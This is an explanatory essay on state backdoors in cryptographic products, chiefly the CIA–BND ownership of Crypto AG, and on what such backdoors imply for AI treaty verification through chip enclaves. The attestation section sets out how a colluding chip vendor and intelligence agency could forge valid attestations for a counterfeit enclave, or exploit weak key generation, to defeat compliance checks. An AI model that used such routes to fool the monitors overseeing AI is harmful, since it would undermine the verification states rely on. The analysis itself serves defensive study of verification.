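# State backdoors in commercial cryptographic and computing hardware, and what they imply for AI verification by chip enclaves

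## What a backdoor is, and why an enclave depends on its maker

A backdoor is a hidden way past a product's stated protection, left there on purpose for later use. Intelligence services have good reason to want backdoors because the mathematics of cryptography favours the defender. Schneier, Fredrikson and colleagues (2015), in *Surreptitiously Weakening Cryptographic Systems*, point out that each extra bit in a key adds a little to the work of encrypting but multiplies the work of breaking the encryption. A service that cannot break a good cipher may still be able to arrange for its target to buy a bad one. Two services secretly owned Crypto AG, a maker of cipher machines. The design of Dual_EC_DRBG, a public American standard for generating random numbers, allowed for a secret key. Critics have accused governments and chip companies of much more, some of it never proved.

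The same worry applies to several proposals for agreements between states on AI, which rely on enclaves, also called trusted execution environments. These are protected areas of a processor whose contents the machine's owner and operating system should not be able to read or alter. An enclave can send an outsider a signed statement about the code it is running, but the outsider's confidence in that statement ultimately depends on trusting the company that made the chip. A state that used enclaves to check on a rival would be relying on a vendor's security product, as Crypto AG's customers did.

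### Three marks of a backdoor

A backdoor is a way into a product that somebody deliberately placed there without telling the owner, and that lets in anyone who holds a certain secret. The secret can be a password, a mathematical key, or just the knowledge that one strange input has a strange effect. *Backdoors*, by Thomas and Francillon, lists a D-Link router that skipped its login for any browser that gave a particular string instead of its usual name. Much of that string is "edit by 04882 joel backdoor" written backwards.

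They define a backdoor similarly, as an intentional construct, known to whoever built the system and unknown to its user, that undermines the security the user expects. They divide every backdoor into four parts. On the D-Link router, the input source is the network connection, the trigger is the comparison with the secret string, the payload is the jump past the password check, and the privileged state is that of a logged-in user. The backdoor needs all four to work.

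The secret keeps other people out much better in some backdoors than in others. If using a weakness takes a long mathematical key, a rival who discovers the weakness still cannot use it, but if knowing the trick is enough, anyone who finds it can get in. The assumption that only the service that planted a weakness can use it is called exclusive access or, in American usage, "nobody but us" (NOBUS). Schneier and colleagues note that this exclusivity ends once the key is leaked or stolen.

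An accidental flaw can do as much damage as a backdoor, but nobody put it there for later use. In 2006 a developer at Debian, which distributes a version of the Linux operating system, disabled two lines in a cryptographic library because a debugging tool complained about them. Those lines supplied most of the unpredictability in the keys, and until 2008 affected systems could generate only 32,767 different key pairs. Schneier and colleagues see no reason to doubt that it was an honest mistake. A disclosed access function lacks the secrecy of a backdoor. Lotus sold export copies of its Notes software that gave the US National Security Agency (NSA) part of every encryption key. Lotus described this in its technical documentation, though many customers may never have noticed.

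A vendor's ordinary update channel is harder to classify. It lets an outside company replace the software on a machine, which is more power than most backdoors give. Zdziarski (2016), in *Backdoor*, applies a test of intent, consent and access. A mechanism is a backdoor if it subverts the purpose its maker disclosed, runs without the owner's consent, and is controlled by somebody the owner does not know about. An update service that installs only the kind of software the maker described is not a backdoor, but a hidden component of the service that let in other code would be one. If criminals broke into the service and sent out their own code, Zdziarski would call it a compromised mechanism. The distinction is sensible, but it depends on the vendor's conduct and disclosures, so an engineer who examined the channel the day before a malicious update might find nothing wrong with it.

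### A forgotten password and a planted typing error

Factory passwords are a borderline case of a backdoor. *CVE-2025-20309* (2025), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes one in Cisco's software for managing business communications. The root account, which has full control of the machine, came with a fixed password that customers could not change or delete. SecurityWeek reported Cisco's explanation that the credentials were reserved for use during development. The flaw scored 10 out of 10 for severity, and Cisco issued a patch.

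Specialists would classify this differently. Thomas and Francillon treat a hard-coded password as intentional because the program contains an explicit path from the password to the access, and they want makers held accountable for it. Zdziarski's example of a backdoor is a router with a "golden key" maintenance password. *ROSA* (2025), a paper on finding backdoors by automated testing, allows for unintentional ones and gives forgotten debugging access as its example. But deliberate placement has to mean placement in the product that customers receive. Somebody at Cisco meant the account to exist in the laboratory. If it was left in the shipped version by oversight, it was an accidental flaw with all the effects of a backdoor. If an internal message showed that a manager knew about the account and shipped the product anyway, the account would count as a backdoor, even though the code would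 be the same.

A deliberate backdoor can also look like an accidental bug. In November 2003 an unknown person apparently broke into a server that held a copy of the Linux source code and added two lines to a function called wait4. The lines looked like routine error checking, but one contained `current->uid = 0` instead of the expected `current->uid == 0`. In the C programming language, `==` tests whether the user's number is zero, while `=` sets it to zero, the administrator's number. Any program that called wait4 with a certain forbidden combination of options would have gained full control of the machine. C programmers do make this mistake by accident. According to Princeton CITP's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003*, this one was exposed because it lacked the pointer to a record of approval that every approved change carried.

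A later example is the backdoor in xz, a compression library in many Linux systems. An attacker using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years as a diligent contributor before planting it. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes how the backdoor watched for hidden commands at the start of a remote login. In February 2024 the same account also put a stray full stop into a build file, which prevented a protective feature from switching on. The maintainer, Lasse Collin, removed the full stop in a change titled "Fix sabotaged Landlock sandbox check", which Velvindron (2024) passed on to other developers in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*.

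Taken alone, the full stop looks like a typing error, and Thomas and Francillon concede that nobody can tell a deniable backdoor from an accidental vulnerability on technical grounds. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as logs of who made a change and how, a comparison of successive releases, or code that serves only to raise privileges and never runs in normal use.

### Points of entry

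A product passes through many hands on its way to the customer, and it stays within the vendor's reach afterwards.

| Point of entry | What a saboteur does there | Who receives the weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership of the vendor | Buys or controls the company and decides what it sells | Whichever customers the owner chooses |
| Standard | Steers a published specification towards a weak design | Everyone who follows the standard |
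| Source code | Slips a change into the program | Users of that program |
| Chip design | Adds circuitry, perhaps inside a block from another supplier | Buyers of every chip of that design |
| Factory | Alters the circuit in manufacture, or swaps the silicon inside the package | Buyers of the affected batch |
| Transit | Opens the shipment, alters the device and sends it on | One chosen buyer |
| Updates | Sends out new software or firmware under the vendor's signature | Every customer, or a selected few |

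Schneier and colleagues describe a trade-off. Corrupting a public standard takes many people and a lot of persuasion, but the weakness reaches many users and is hard to withdraw. A flaw in one product may need only one engineer and is easier to deny, but it lasts only until somebody fixes it. In hardware, a flaw can be permanent. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), drawing on a survey by Ilhan and colleagues, lists malicious design blocks from third parties, changes to the chemical doping of the silicon, and substitution of the chip inside its package, and notes that none of these can be patched after deployment.

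A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuit. An implant is a component or piece of firmware added to a device to give an outsider access. Interdiction means intercepting equipment between seller and buyer to alter it. Designers of secure devices often have to assume that some of these dangers are absent. *Resource-constrained Remote Attestation of Smart Meters Using Merkle Trees* (2026), for instance, assumes the manufacturer is honest and finds that the main remaining exposure is in handling and transport before installation, and in the installation itself.

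### Four grades of evidence

Accusations of sabotage are easy to make, and the evidence behind them varies widely. A claim is *documented* if official findings or authenticated internal papers show it, and *reconstructed* if technical analysis of the product shows it. It is *alleged* if sources assert it but nobody has publicly produced an example, and *possible* if researchers have shown only that somebody could do it.

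Claims about the same affair can have different grades. In the Linux case, the mechanism is reconstructed, because any programmer can read the lines that somebody planted, but the claim that the NSA wrote them is only possible. Documents and technical analysis also tend to answer different questions. An internal memo may identify the culprit but describe the mechanism only vaguely, while taking a device apart may show exactly how the mechanism works but not who ordered it.

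### Why keys need unpredictable numbers

A key protects nothing if an attacker can guess it. Cryptographers call unpredictability entropy and measure it in bits. A key with *n* bits of entropy could be any of 2ⁿ equally likely values. With 128 bits, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities, too many to search. The Debian mistake cut the entropy to 15 bits, or about 33,000 possibilities, so an attacker could compute every possible key in advance.

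Keys come from a random number generator, which gathers entropy from a physical source and then uses a fixed calculation to stretch it into as many random-looking bits as the system needs. The stretching makes sabotage hard to see. Even when only 15 bits of real unpredictability went in, the output looks random and the product works as usual. Schneier and colleagues warn that statistical tests may miss the fault.

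Signatures can be less forgiving still. In the Digital Signature Algorithm, a signature on a message with fingerprint *h* is a pair of numbers *r* and *s*, where

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *xr*) mod *q*.

Here *x* is the signer's permanent private key, *q* is a public constant, and *k* is a new random number that the signer picks for each signature. Anyone who can predict *k* can rearrange the equation into *x* = (*sk* − *h*)*r*⁻¹ mod *q*, where every quantity on the right is known. Predicting *k* once is therefore enough to compute the permanent key and sign anything in the victim's name.

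### How an enclave attests

Attestation is a chip's signed statement of which code it is running and in what state. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains the general procedure, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) traces it on the H100, an Nvidia AI chip.

1. The maker burns a secret number into the chip during manufacture. The chip derives a private key from it, and the maker issues a certificate, a signed document vouching that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
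2. As the machine starts, each layer of software measures the next before handing over control. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that comes out differently if anything in the code changes.
3. The outsider sends a fresh random number. The chip signs a report containing that number and the measurements, so nobody can pass off an old report as new. On the H100 the report holds 64 measurement records.
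4. The outsider checks the signature, then the certificate that vouches for the signing key, then the certificate that vouches for that one, and so on up the chain. The H100's chain has five certificates, and the last is Nvidia's own root certificate, which vouches for itself.
5. The outsider compares the measurements with the values that the approved software should produce, and sends confidential data only if they all match.

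The comparison is useful only to someone who knows which code produces which fingerprint. For most of the software, Trask and colleagues rely on reproducible builds, where the source is public and anyone who compiles it gets an identical file and therefore an identical hash. This doesn't work for microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor, or for the firmware of the processor's security unit, because both are closed. For those they trust the vendor. They call this unavoidable, since the vendor's key signs the attestation, and they point out that this code is the same for every user of the hardware, so the operator of a data centre cannot change it to target one victim.

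The root of trust is the component or organisation whose honesty all later checks assume. For an enclave, it is the chip vendor and the keys it puts in the chip. Checking an H100 also depends on two Nvidia services. The outsider's software queries one to learn whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates, and downloads the list of correct measurements from the other. Vendors often write the checking software too, as Intel does, although *TrustMee* (2026) also mentions projects independent of the vendors. Gu and colleagues had to piece together the H100's design from patents, open driver code and intercepted messages, because most of the relevant firmware is closed and the public specifications omit many details.

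A valid signature therefore shows that the report was signed with a key that the vendor vouches for. Trask and colleagues say that the guarantee fails if the manufacturer and the operator of the computer collude. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes how a manufacturer and a spy agency could together issue valid attestations for a counterfeit enclave, which could then join a network, perhaps unnoticed. This would not necessarily let the agency read a genuine enclave that was already running. Weak random numbers would create a separate vulnerability. Each time an enclave starts, it makes a new key to encrypt its memory and a new key pair for its connection to the outsider. An attacker who can guess those keys can defeat the encryption even if every signature is valid.

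### Two states checking each other

Suppose two rival states agree to limit how they train or use powerful AI models, and neither will let the other's inspectors look inside its systems. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes using a mechanism on the chip as the trusted third party, which would confirm compliance without revealing sensitive technical details. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes one kind of agreement in which states would add the mechanism to a significant fraction of their data-centre AI chips and use it to prove to each other that they were following common rules. The chip would not enforce those rules, but a state that failed to supply the proof would face retaliation by other means. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) outlines how states could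 examine a finished model. One state would load the model into an enclave, the other would load its tests, and the enclave would run only code that both had approved. Matching measurements of the code and the model would show that the model under test was the one in use. Trask and colleagues have done this on a small scale between organisations, running private test questions from the benchmark body MLCommons against a Google model in an H100 enclave. Their design hid each side's material from the other. Larger models need many chips at once, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a newer generation that also encrypts the links between chips. Whichever chips the two states chose, both would check signatures against the manufacturer's root certificate.

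## Crypto AG, a cipher-machine maker owned by two intelligence services

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments around the world. From June 1970 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly owned it in equal shares, and from 1994 the CIA owned it alone. The agencies decided which customers got secure machines and which got machines whose traffic the agencies could break, which they called *readable*. American influence over the company began about twenty years before the purchase, with an understanding between two friends.

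### The leaked CIA history

Most of the evidence comes from *MINERVA – A History*, an internal CIA account named after the agencies' codename for the company. The account is 96 pages long, according to Kornbluh's *The CIA rigged foreign spy devices for years* (2020). American intelligence officers wrote it after 2000 with help from German colleagues. A copy later reached journalists at the *Washington Post* and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF, who broke the story in February 2020. The *Post*'s reporters wrote that they read all of the documents but that their source let them publish only excerpts (quoted in Hackaday's *Project Rubicon*, 2020).

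The Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, obtained its own copy of the history. Its report, *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), accepted the document as authentic but called its account of events in Switzerland often imprecise and in some details provably false. The committee suspected that the American authors knew little about the country, and assumed that they had otherwise reported what they heard as well as they could. The curators of Crypto Museum, an online museum of cipher equipment, advised the journalists on technical matters and found another mistake. The history says that the NSA mathematician Peter Jenks died in 1979, but he left the agency that year and died in 1989, according to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*.

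None of these errors affects the central claim. The ownership can be treated as documented, and the declassified papers of the American cryptologist William Friedman independently support the account of the early years. The history's figures for how much traffic the agencies read deserve more caution, because they come from a service describing its own success.

### From an understanding to a purchase

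Boris Hagelin, the Russian-born Swede who founded Crypto AG, made his fortune in the Second World War, when the US Army adopted his M-209 cipher machine and had about 140,000 built. After the war most countries used Hagelin's machines, and American codebreakers could read the messages, but his next model, the CX-52, threatened to end that. In January 1950 Friedman, a friend of Hagelin's, suggested paying him $700,000 to sell only machines the Americans could break and to let them control sales of the CX-52. Friedman's superiors rejected the plan, and rejected a revised version in June 1951. According to Crypto Museum, Hagelin went home and behaved as if they had agreed. He passed on details of his customers, and in 1952 he sent Friedman a nearly finished CX-52 to examine.

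Nobody wrote the understanding down, so its starting date is uncertain. The *Post* and ZDF trace it to a 1951 meeting at the Cosmos Club in Washington. The National Security Archive (2020), a research centre that has published some of Friedman's papers, believes the first agreement to limit what certain customers could buy came in February 1955, when Friedman took an authorised proposal to Hagelin's factory and Hagelin promptly accepted it. Both may be right if the two men agreed to cooperate in 1951 and settled the terms in 1955.

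Hagelin lost sales under the arrangement. Unsold machines piled up, and in 1957 he quietly sold 347 of them to countries the Americans did not want to have them. The CIA planned to buy the company for $2 million, but in 1959 accountants valued it at less than that and the NSA withdrew its support. The CIA settled for a written licensing agreement, which Hagelin signed on 10 November 1960. He received $600,000 for lost sales and $75,000 a year as a consultant. He could sell anything to Switzerland, Sweden and the members of NATO, but for other countries he had to follow a chart of what he could sell.

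In 1967 the French and German intelligence services offered to buy the company, and Hagelin told the CIA. After hesitating for more than two years, the Americans joined the Germans on condition that the French stayed out. The sale took place on 4 June 1970 for 25 million Swiss francs, and on 12 June the BND transferred half the shares to the CIA. Crypto Museum puts the price at about $7 million, half from each partner, while Kornbluh gives $5.75 million. At the official exchange rate of about 4.37 francs to the dollar, 25 million francs was worth $5.7 million, so the higher figure may be the budget the partners had agreed on in 1969.

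The BND left in 1994. The company was no longer making much money, and Iran's arrest of the salesman Hans Bühler had raised the risk of exposure. The CIA bought the German half after a trustee valued the shares at $17.1 million. Kjell-Ove Widman, a mathematician who had worked inside the company for the agencies since about 1980, had thought joint ownership let each partner keep a check on the other, and he had doubts about what a single owner would do. A BND officer later said that the Americans soon changed some algorithms so that the Germans could no longer break them. According to the CIA, it went on sharing the results.

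The leaked history stops in 1995, so the evidence for the final years is thinner. The Swiss committee established that after 2001 Switzerland's intelligence service still needed American consent to learn the details of the weak machines. The CIA's ownership ended in 2018, when buyers took over the business in parts. The original company went into liquidation in 2019.

### How the owners stayed hidden

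Hagelin had created most of the cover himself, to save tax. Crypto AG belonged to a holding company in Liechtenstein, whose official owner was an entity set up by a local law firm, Marxer and Goop. The real owners held bearer shares, which belong to whoever has the paper certificates, so no register named them. Anyone who asked could trace the ownership only as far as the law firm, which did not discuss its clients.

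For the purchase, the BND added further layers in four steps.

1. The office that managed the West German government's property gave the money to Deutsche Treuhand Gesellschaft, a German trustee company.
2. The trustee company bought Hagelin's rights in the holding company. The law firm's entity remained the official owner and signed a transfer form with the new owner's name left blank.
3. The trustee company passed the form to the property office, which passed it to the BND.
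4. The BND handed half of the shares to the CIA under a separate memorandum.

The law firm therefore believed that the trustee company was the owner, the trustee company believed it was acting for the property office, and neither knew about the CIA.

Siemens, the German electronics company, was originally going to pay for half of Crypto AG, but it backed out in December 1969. It agreed instead to provide an outside advisory board and to pose as the owner if anybody asked. This cover story was believable because Siemens was helping with new products and Heinz Wagner, who became chief executive in 1976, had come from there. The partners intended even the French and Swedish services to think that Siemens was the owner. Around 2000, when the press was repeating old accusations, Crypto AG's chief executive Armin Huber claimed that the Liechtenstein structure made any involvement by a third party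 impossible.

### Weaker models and different manuals

The first way of controlling customers was to decide who could buy which machine. The CX-52 was a mechanical machine with six wheels, each with a different number of positions. Every position had a pin that the user could set as active or inactive. For each letter of a message, the pins determined how far the printing wheel turned, and then the six wheels advanced. The security depended partly on how many letters it took for the wheels to return to their starting arrangement. If wheels with 29, 31, 37, 41, 43 and 47 positions all move one place per letter, they return after about 2.8 billion letters, because those numbers have no common factors. Wheels with 25, 26, 34, 38, 42 and 46 positions return after only about 101 million.

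Crypto Museum's *Hagelin CX-52* describes three wheel-driven versions of the machine. The strongest, the CX-52a, had the longer cycle, and the weakest, the CX-52c, had the shorter one. The CX-52a's wheels moved irregularly, which made it stronger still but meant that the length of its cycle depended on the settings. The letters at the ends of these names were secret and did not appear on the machine's label. Another version replaced the wheels with a tape of random characters that was used only once, a method that is unbreakable if the operator follows the rules. Hagelin was supposed to offer this version only to friendly countries, but the NSA would not tell him which countries were its targets, and he sold a large batch to Brazil. When he learned of the mistake in 1960, he persuaded the Brazilians to exchange the machines for a model that the NSA could break.

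Friedman's report on a 1957 visit describes a plan for three levels of security. Countries oriented towards the West would get the most secure machines, and friendly neutrals the next most secure. The weakest would go to "countries of doubtful orientation" and those leaning towards the Soviet bloc, a group that included Indonesia, India and Egypt. The instructions for each level would carry secret printed marks so that insiders could tell them apart.

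Manuals mattered because a careless user could set up even a good CX-52 with a short cycle. The CX-52b is the simplest example, since it moved every wheel by the same fixed number of places. A wheel with 42 positions returns to its start after 42 letters if it moves one place per letter, but after seven if it moves six. A customer whose manual recommended a short-cycle setting would have had little reason to object.

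How far the agencies did this is less certain than the rest of the story. Crypto Museum's *Exploitable weaknesses in a cipher system* states as fact that rigged manuals told users to choose settings with short cycles. The National Security Archive considers the exact method of weakening the CX-52 unknown, but thinks Friedman's letters support the theory that different customers got different manuals. In one letter, he mentions that he is preparing the CX-52 booklet himself. According to the leaked history, the manuals the NSA had promised in the 1950s never appeared, and the agencies agreed to rewrite the instructions only after 1963. One surviving manual, for the French military police, fits the theory because it gives more advice on proper use than other customers got, though a manual containing plainly bad advice would be stronger evidence.

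In the mid-1960s Jenks built the weakness into the machine itself, which made the manual less important. His modified CX-52M always produced a long cycle, so users could no longer choose a short one by mistake, but the NSA could predict how the wheels would move. Crypto AG advertised the CX-52M as an improvement and customers ordered it in large numbers, although it was weaker than a carefully set up CX-52.

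### A keystream that its designer can predict

Jenks then did the same for the H-460, the company's first electronic machine, introduced in 1970. Machines of this kind encrypt with a keystream, a long run of ones and zeros. The sender's machine adds the keystream to the message bit by bit, counting 1 + 1 as 0. The receiver's machine makes the same keystream from the same key and adds it again, which restores the message.

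The keystream comes from shift registers, which are rows of cells that each hold one bit. At every step, the bits in a register move one cell to the left, and the leftmost bit becomes the output. The machine fills the empty cell on the right with the sum of the bits that were in chosen cells before the move.

Consider a four-cell register that adds its first two cells to get each new bit. If it starts as 1000, it puts out 1 and the new bit is 1 + 0 = 1, so it becomes 0001. Its full output is 100010011010111, which then repeats. The eight ones and seven zeros are in no obvious order, but anyone who knows the rule and sees four bits in a row can calculate all the others. Designers therefore combine several registers. For example, a machine could combine this register, A, with registers B and C. B has three cells and adds its first two, while C has five and adds its first and third. The keystream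 is A + (B × C).

| Stream | First 15 bits |
|---|---|
| A | 1 0 0 0 1 0 0 1 1 0 1 0 1 1 1 |
| B | 1 0 0 1 0 1 1 1 0 0 1 0 1 1 1 |
| C | 1 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 |
| Keystream | 0 0 0 0 1 1 0 1 1 0 0 0 1 1 0 |

An eavesdropper can often get a stretch of keystream by guessing part of a message, such as a standard greeting, and subtracting it from the encrypted text. The eavesdropper then has to find the registers' starting states. There are 15 × 7 × 31 = 3,255 possible combinations, excluding registers full of zeros, and without a better method the eavesdropper has to try them all.

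The designer knows how to find A's start without first finding B's and C's. B × C is 1 only when both bits are 1, which happens about a quarter of the time, so the keystream agrees with A in roughly three places out of four. The designer tries each of A's 15 possible starts. The correct one, 1000, agrees with the keystream in 11 of the 15 places, and no other start agrees in more than nine. B and C must both have been 1 in the four places where A and the keystream differ, and at least one of them must have been 0 in the other 11. This is enough to work out how B and C started. With 20 cells in each register, the designer would have to try only about a million starts for A, instead of about a billion billion combinations of all three.

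The example is invented because the design of the H-460 is not public. Crypto Museum's *H-460* includes photographs of the inside of a later version, but still asks readers for a detailed description of its logic. Methods of this general type did work on real machines. In 2018 the former Dutch codebreaker Jaap van Tuyll described an attack on ciphers made from shift registers. Willi Meier and Othmar Staffelbach had published the method in 1989, but according to Crypto Museum, codebreakers already knew it by then.

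### A weak cipher, with one exception

The NSA had no master key to these machines and had to break each cipher. It often aimed for a weakness that a Cray supercomputer could only just exploit, assuming that nobody else had that much computing power. Its exclusive access therefore depended on keeping its lead in mathematics and computing. Crypto Museum thinks Cuba could probably break at least some H-460 traffic from 1984. In 1988 Cuba gave its analysis and decryption software to East Germany's secret police.

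In 1998 the journalist Wayne Madsen reported that Crypto AG's machines sent the secret key along with the encrypted message. Crypto Museum considers the rest of his article accurate but says that this was true of only one machine, the CSE-280. Crypto Museum's *CSE-280* describes it as a military radio with voice encryption that came out in 1971. The German cipher authority, the ZfCh, designed its algorithm, which hid the key in the synchronisation signal at the start of each transmission. The radio offered 10³² possible keys, far too many to search, but a listener who knew where the key was hidden could read it from the signal. This trick was also easier to discover than a weak algorithm. After Syria complained in 1976, Crypto AG's head of development, Peter Frutiger, gave Syria a secure version, and the NSA lost access to that traffic.

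### From the NSA to the factory

Most of Crypto AG's engineers did not know who owned the company, so the agencies needed a plausible source for their algorithms. On the German side, the ZfCh gave its designs to Siemens, whose advisory board recommended them to Crypto AG. The Americans used Intercom Associates, a cover firm the CIA created in June 1974. According to Crypto Museum's *Intercom Associates*, the firm had no real office. Its telephone rang at a lawyer's, where a secretary told callers that the person they wanted was out. Its supposed employees worked for the CIA and the NSA and carried business cards the CIA had made.

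The HC-500 series succeeded the H-460 and used an NSA algorithm. Intercom Associates took the algorithm to Motorola, whose engineers in Phoenix wrote it as software for one of their own microprocessors, and Crypto AG built the HC-570 around the result. The first 30 machines went on sale in early 1977. Motorola's chief executive, Bob Galvin, knew that the CIA and NSA were behind the design but thought that Siemens owned Crypto AG. The HC-570 was expensive and sold poorly. Siemens supplied a teleprinter for the HC-550, a simpler machine with the same logic, and developed a portable machine, the HC-520, and both models sold well.

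Evidence of this route was public long before the CIA history leaked. In 1995 the *Baltimore Sun* published minutes of a meeting between Crypto AG, Motorola and Intercom Associates on 19 and 20 August 1975. The minutes listed Nora Mackebee of the NSA and Herb Frank of the CIA as attendees representing Intercom Associates. Crypto AG's chief executive dismissed the story as nonsense.

The agencies also had to replace algorithms when their weaknesses became too obvious. In 1979 a Crypto AG engineer worked out that 100 characters of known plaintext were enough to break an HC-500 machine. The NSA quickly designed a replacement algorithm that resisted this attack. A technician installed it on the HC-520 by soldering in three new memory chips. The NSA could still read messages encrypted with the new algorithm, but doing so took more work. In 1981 Widman introduced another version that resisted a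 more advanced known-plaintext attack but left messages as readable to the NSA as the original algorithm had.

### What the agencies could read

According to the leaked history, the NSA was reading about 57% of the enciphered messages it intercepted in 1977, and the CIA estimated that without Crypto AG the figure would have been 29% or less. Around 1980 the NSA could read 96% of intercepted traffic from the electronic machines that the Americans and Germans had influenced, 82% from Hagelin's older mechanical models, and 50% from the CX-52. For new machines made by Gretag, a Swiss competitor that the agencies did not control, the figure was about 7%. The comparison with Gretag is probably the best indication of what the rigging achieved, since both companies sold modern machines to similar customers. All of these figures come from the agencies themselves, and nobody outside has been able to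 check them.

Iran was the most productive target. Crypto Museum reports that the NSA decrypted 19,000 Iranian messages in 1988, between 80 and 90% of the country's total, although Kornbluh gives a similar number for the whole Iran–Iraq War. The Americans also tracked Egypt's negotiating strategy during the 1978 Camp David peace talks. When they invaded Panama in 1989, they learned from decrypted messages that its ruler, Manuel Noriega, was hiding in the Vatican's embassy.

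The operation also made money. Annual sales rose from 15 million francs in 1970 to more than 51 million in 1975, according to *The intelligence coup of the century*, The News International's reprint of the *Post*'s article. The BND spent much of its share of the profits on other operations.

The partners disagreed about spying on allies. At first, all NATO members, as well as Sweden and Switzerland, could buy secure machines. The BND wanted to keep this policy, but the NSA kept removing countries from the group. By the late 1980s, the NSA's targets among Crypto AG's customers included the NATO members Belgium, Greece, Italy, Portugal, Spain and Türkiye.

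## Why Crypto AG's customers and investigators did not find the rigging

Several of Crypto AG's customers found weaknesses in their machines, but most kept buying from the company. A weakness alone did not show that it was deliberate, since honest engineers also design bad ciphers. Even proof that a weakness was deliberate would not have revealed that the CIA and the BND had ordered it. By 1995 former employees had publicly accused the company of nearly everything it had done, but they could not prove it.

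### Repairs that the NSA could still break

In 1976 Italy and Egypt discovered that the H-460, the company's first electronic machine, had a weak algorithm, and they demanded an explanation. Heinz Wagner, the chief executive, who knew the owners' identity, calmed the customers and took the machines back. The company then fitted a different new algorithm for each customer. According to Crypto Museum, the new versions were stronger, but the NSA could still break them with more computing power. Separate algorithms would also have made it harder for two dissatisfied governments to compare findings, though there is no evidence that this was the purpose.

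Egypt complained again in the autumn of 1978, this time about the T-450, a teleprinter encryptor with a similar algorithm. Jürg Spörndli, a Crypto AG engineer who did not know who owned the company, had written a fix that made the machine impenetrable. Dave Frasier of the NSA had written another that strengthened the machine but left it readable. After an internal argument, the company sent Egypt Frasier's version.

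Spörndli also found, in February 1979, that 100 characters of known text were enough to break the HC-500 series. He had probably just attended a seminar by the American mathematician Martin Hellman. The company had already sold more than 1,700 of these machines, and the NSA had expected the algorithm to last at least 20 years. In June the Argentine navy found the same weakness and summoned Wagner to Buenos Aires, where it accepted a replacement algorithm by Frasier that he offered. The CIA suspected that a former employee had tipped off the Argentines, but never proved it.

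Crypto Museum adds that the Argentines really wanted to be able to attack their neighbours' messages, and wanted Crypto AG to promise not to tell those neighbours about the flaw. A government that finds a weakness in a popular machine has a good reason to keep quiet, because it can use the weakness against everyone else who owns one.

The repairs reassured customers because they could test them against the attack they knew. The Argentine navy could check that 100 characters were no longer enough to break the cipher, but it could not check for a method known only to the NSA's mathematicians. Customers faced the same limit with the stronger-looking replacement of 1981. Its designer, Kjell-Ove Widman, openly discussed the old weaknesses with them and truthfully said that the faulty algorithm predated him.

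Around then the owners also agreed that the weakness in a rigged algorithm had to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and, if somebody found it anyway, "easily masked as implementation or human errors". The Daily Herald's *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, a reprint of the *Washington Post*'s investigation, quotes these requirements from the BND's internal history.

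Widman used such an excuse in 1982, after Argentina concluded that its machines had compromised its communications in the Falklands War. He flew to Buenos Aires and blamed a voice scrambler, which really was insecure, but insisted that nobody could break the HC-500 machines. Argentina kept buying them. The Egyptians were harder to satisfy, although the features they now criticised had nothing to do with security. They eventually turned to an Austrian firm, Mils Electronic. Crypto Museum reports that the BND controlled that firm too, but it is unclear how far this control extended to the machines.

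### Engineers outside the secret

An honest engineer at Crypto AG could do more damage to the operation than a suspicious customer, because the engineer could repair the machines. In November 1978, two employees visiting Belgrade saw a method the Yugoslavs had developed to break the MCC-314, an encryptor with a weakness that the Germans had designed. Two NSA officials flew to Frankfurt the next month with a suitable repair and learned that the company's engineers had already given the customer their own.

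Wagner had already dismissed Peter Frutiger, the head of development, on 10 March 1977 for repairing Syria's voice encryptors. The NSA and the CIA were angry because they thought an embittered former employee would be more dangerous than a disloyal current one. The NSA had tried to find Frutiger another job without telling him.

How much Frutiger knew is disputed. According to the CIA's history, he worked out the secret on his own. In February 2020 he told the newspaper *NZZ am Sonntag* that he had known about the project, had actively cooperated with the CIA and NSA, and had left voluntarily because his conscience troubled him. The minutes of the 1975 meeting at Motorola give him some support, since Crypto Museum takes them as evidence that he and two colleagues knew the American consultants came from the intelligence agencies. But a willing partner would hardly have stopped the NSA from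 reading Syria's messages, so his account makes sense only if he turned against the operation while he still worked at Crypto AG.

In 1978 Wagner hired Mengia Caflisch, an electrical engineer who had done radio astronomy research at the University of Maryland. NSA officials thought she was "too bright to remain unwitting". She broke the repaired HC-500 algorithm and then designed an algorithm that the NSA could not break for a new data encryptor, the HC-740. By the time management noticed, 50 machines with her algorithm were too far along the production line to stop. The company sold those to banks, which the agencies did not regard as targets, and put a weak algorithm in the rest.

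The engineers had better evidence of deliberate weakening than any customer, because they repeatedly saw management replace their designs with worse ones from outside. Spörndli told the *Post* that the algorithms "always looked fishy." Wagner eventually admitted to a few of them that the company was not entirely free to do what it wanted. They took him to mean that the German government was imposing restrictions, which was partly right. Spörndli sometimes told himself that it might be better if the Americans knew what dictators were saying to each other, a thought he later called "a cheap self-excuse".

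Widman, whom the agencies recruited in 1979, partly solved this problem. He reworked his colleagues' strong algorithms into ones the agencies could break, and nobody on the staff had the mathematical standing to overrule him. Still, the hardest part of his job was explaining to the engineers why the changes were necessary.

### A tip to the police

In 1977 a former head of research and development at Crypto AG, evidently Frutiger, approached the Swiss federal police through officers he knew from military service. He told them, correctly, that German and American intelligence owned the company and that it weakened machines for export on their orders. The Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, the parliamentary committee that later investigated the affair, found the police file.

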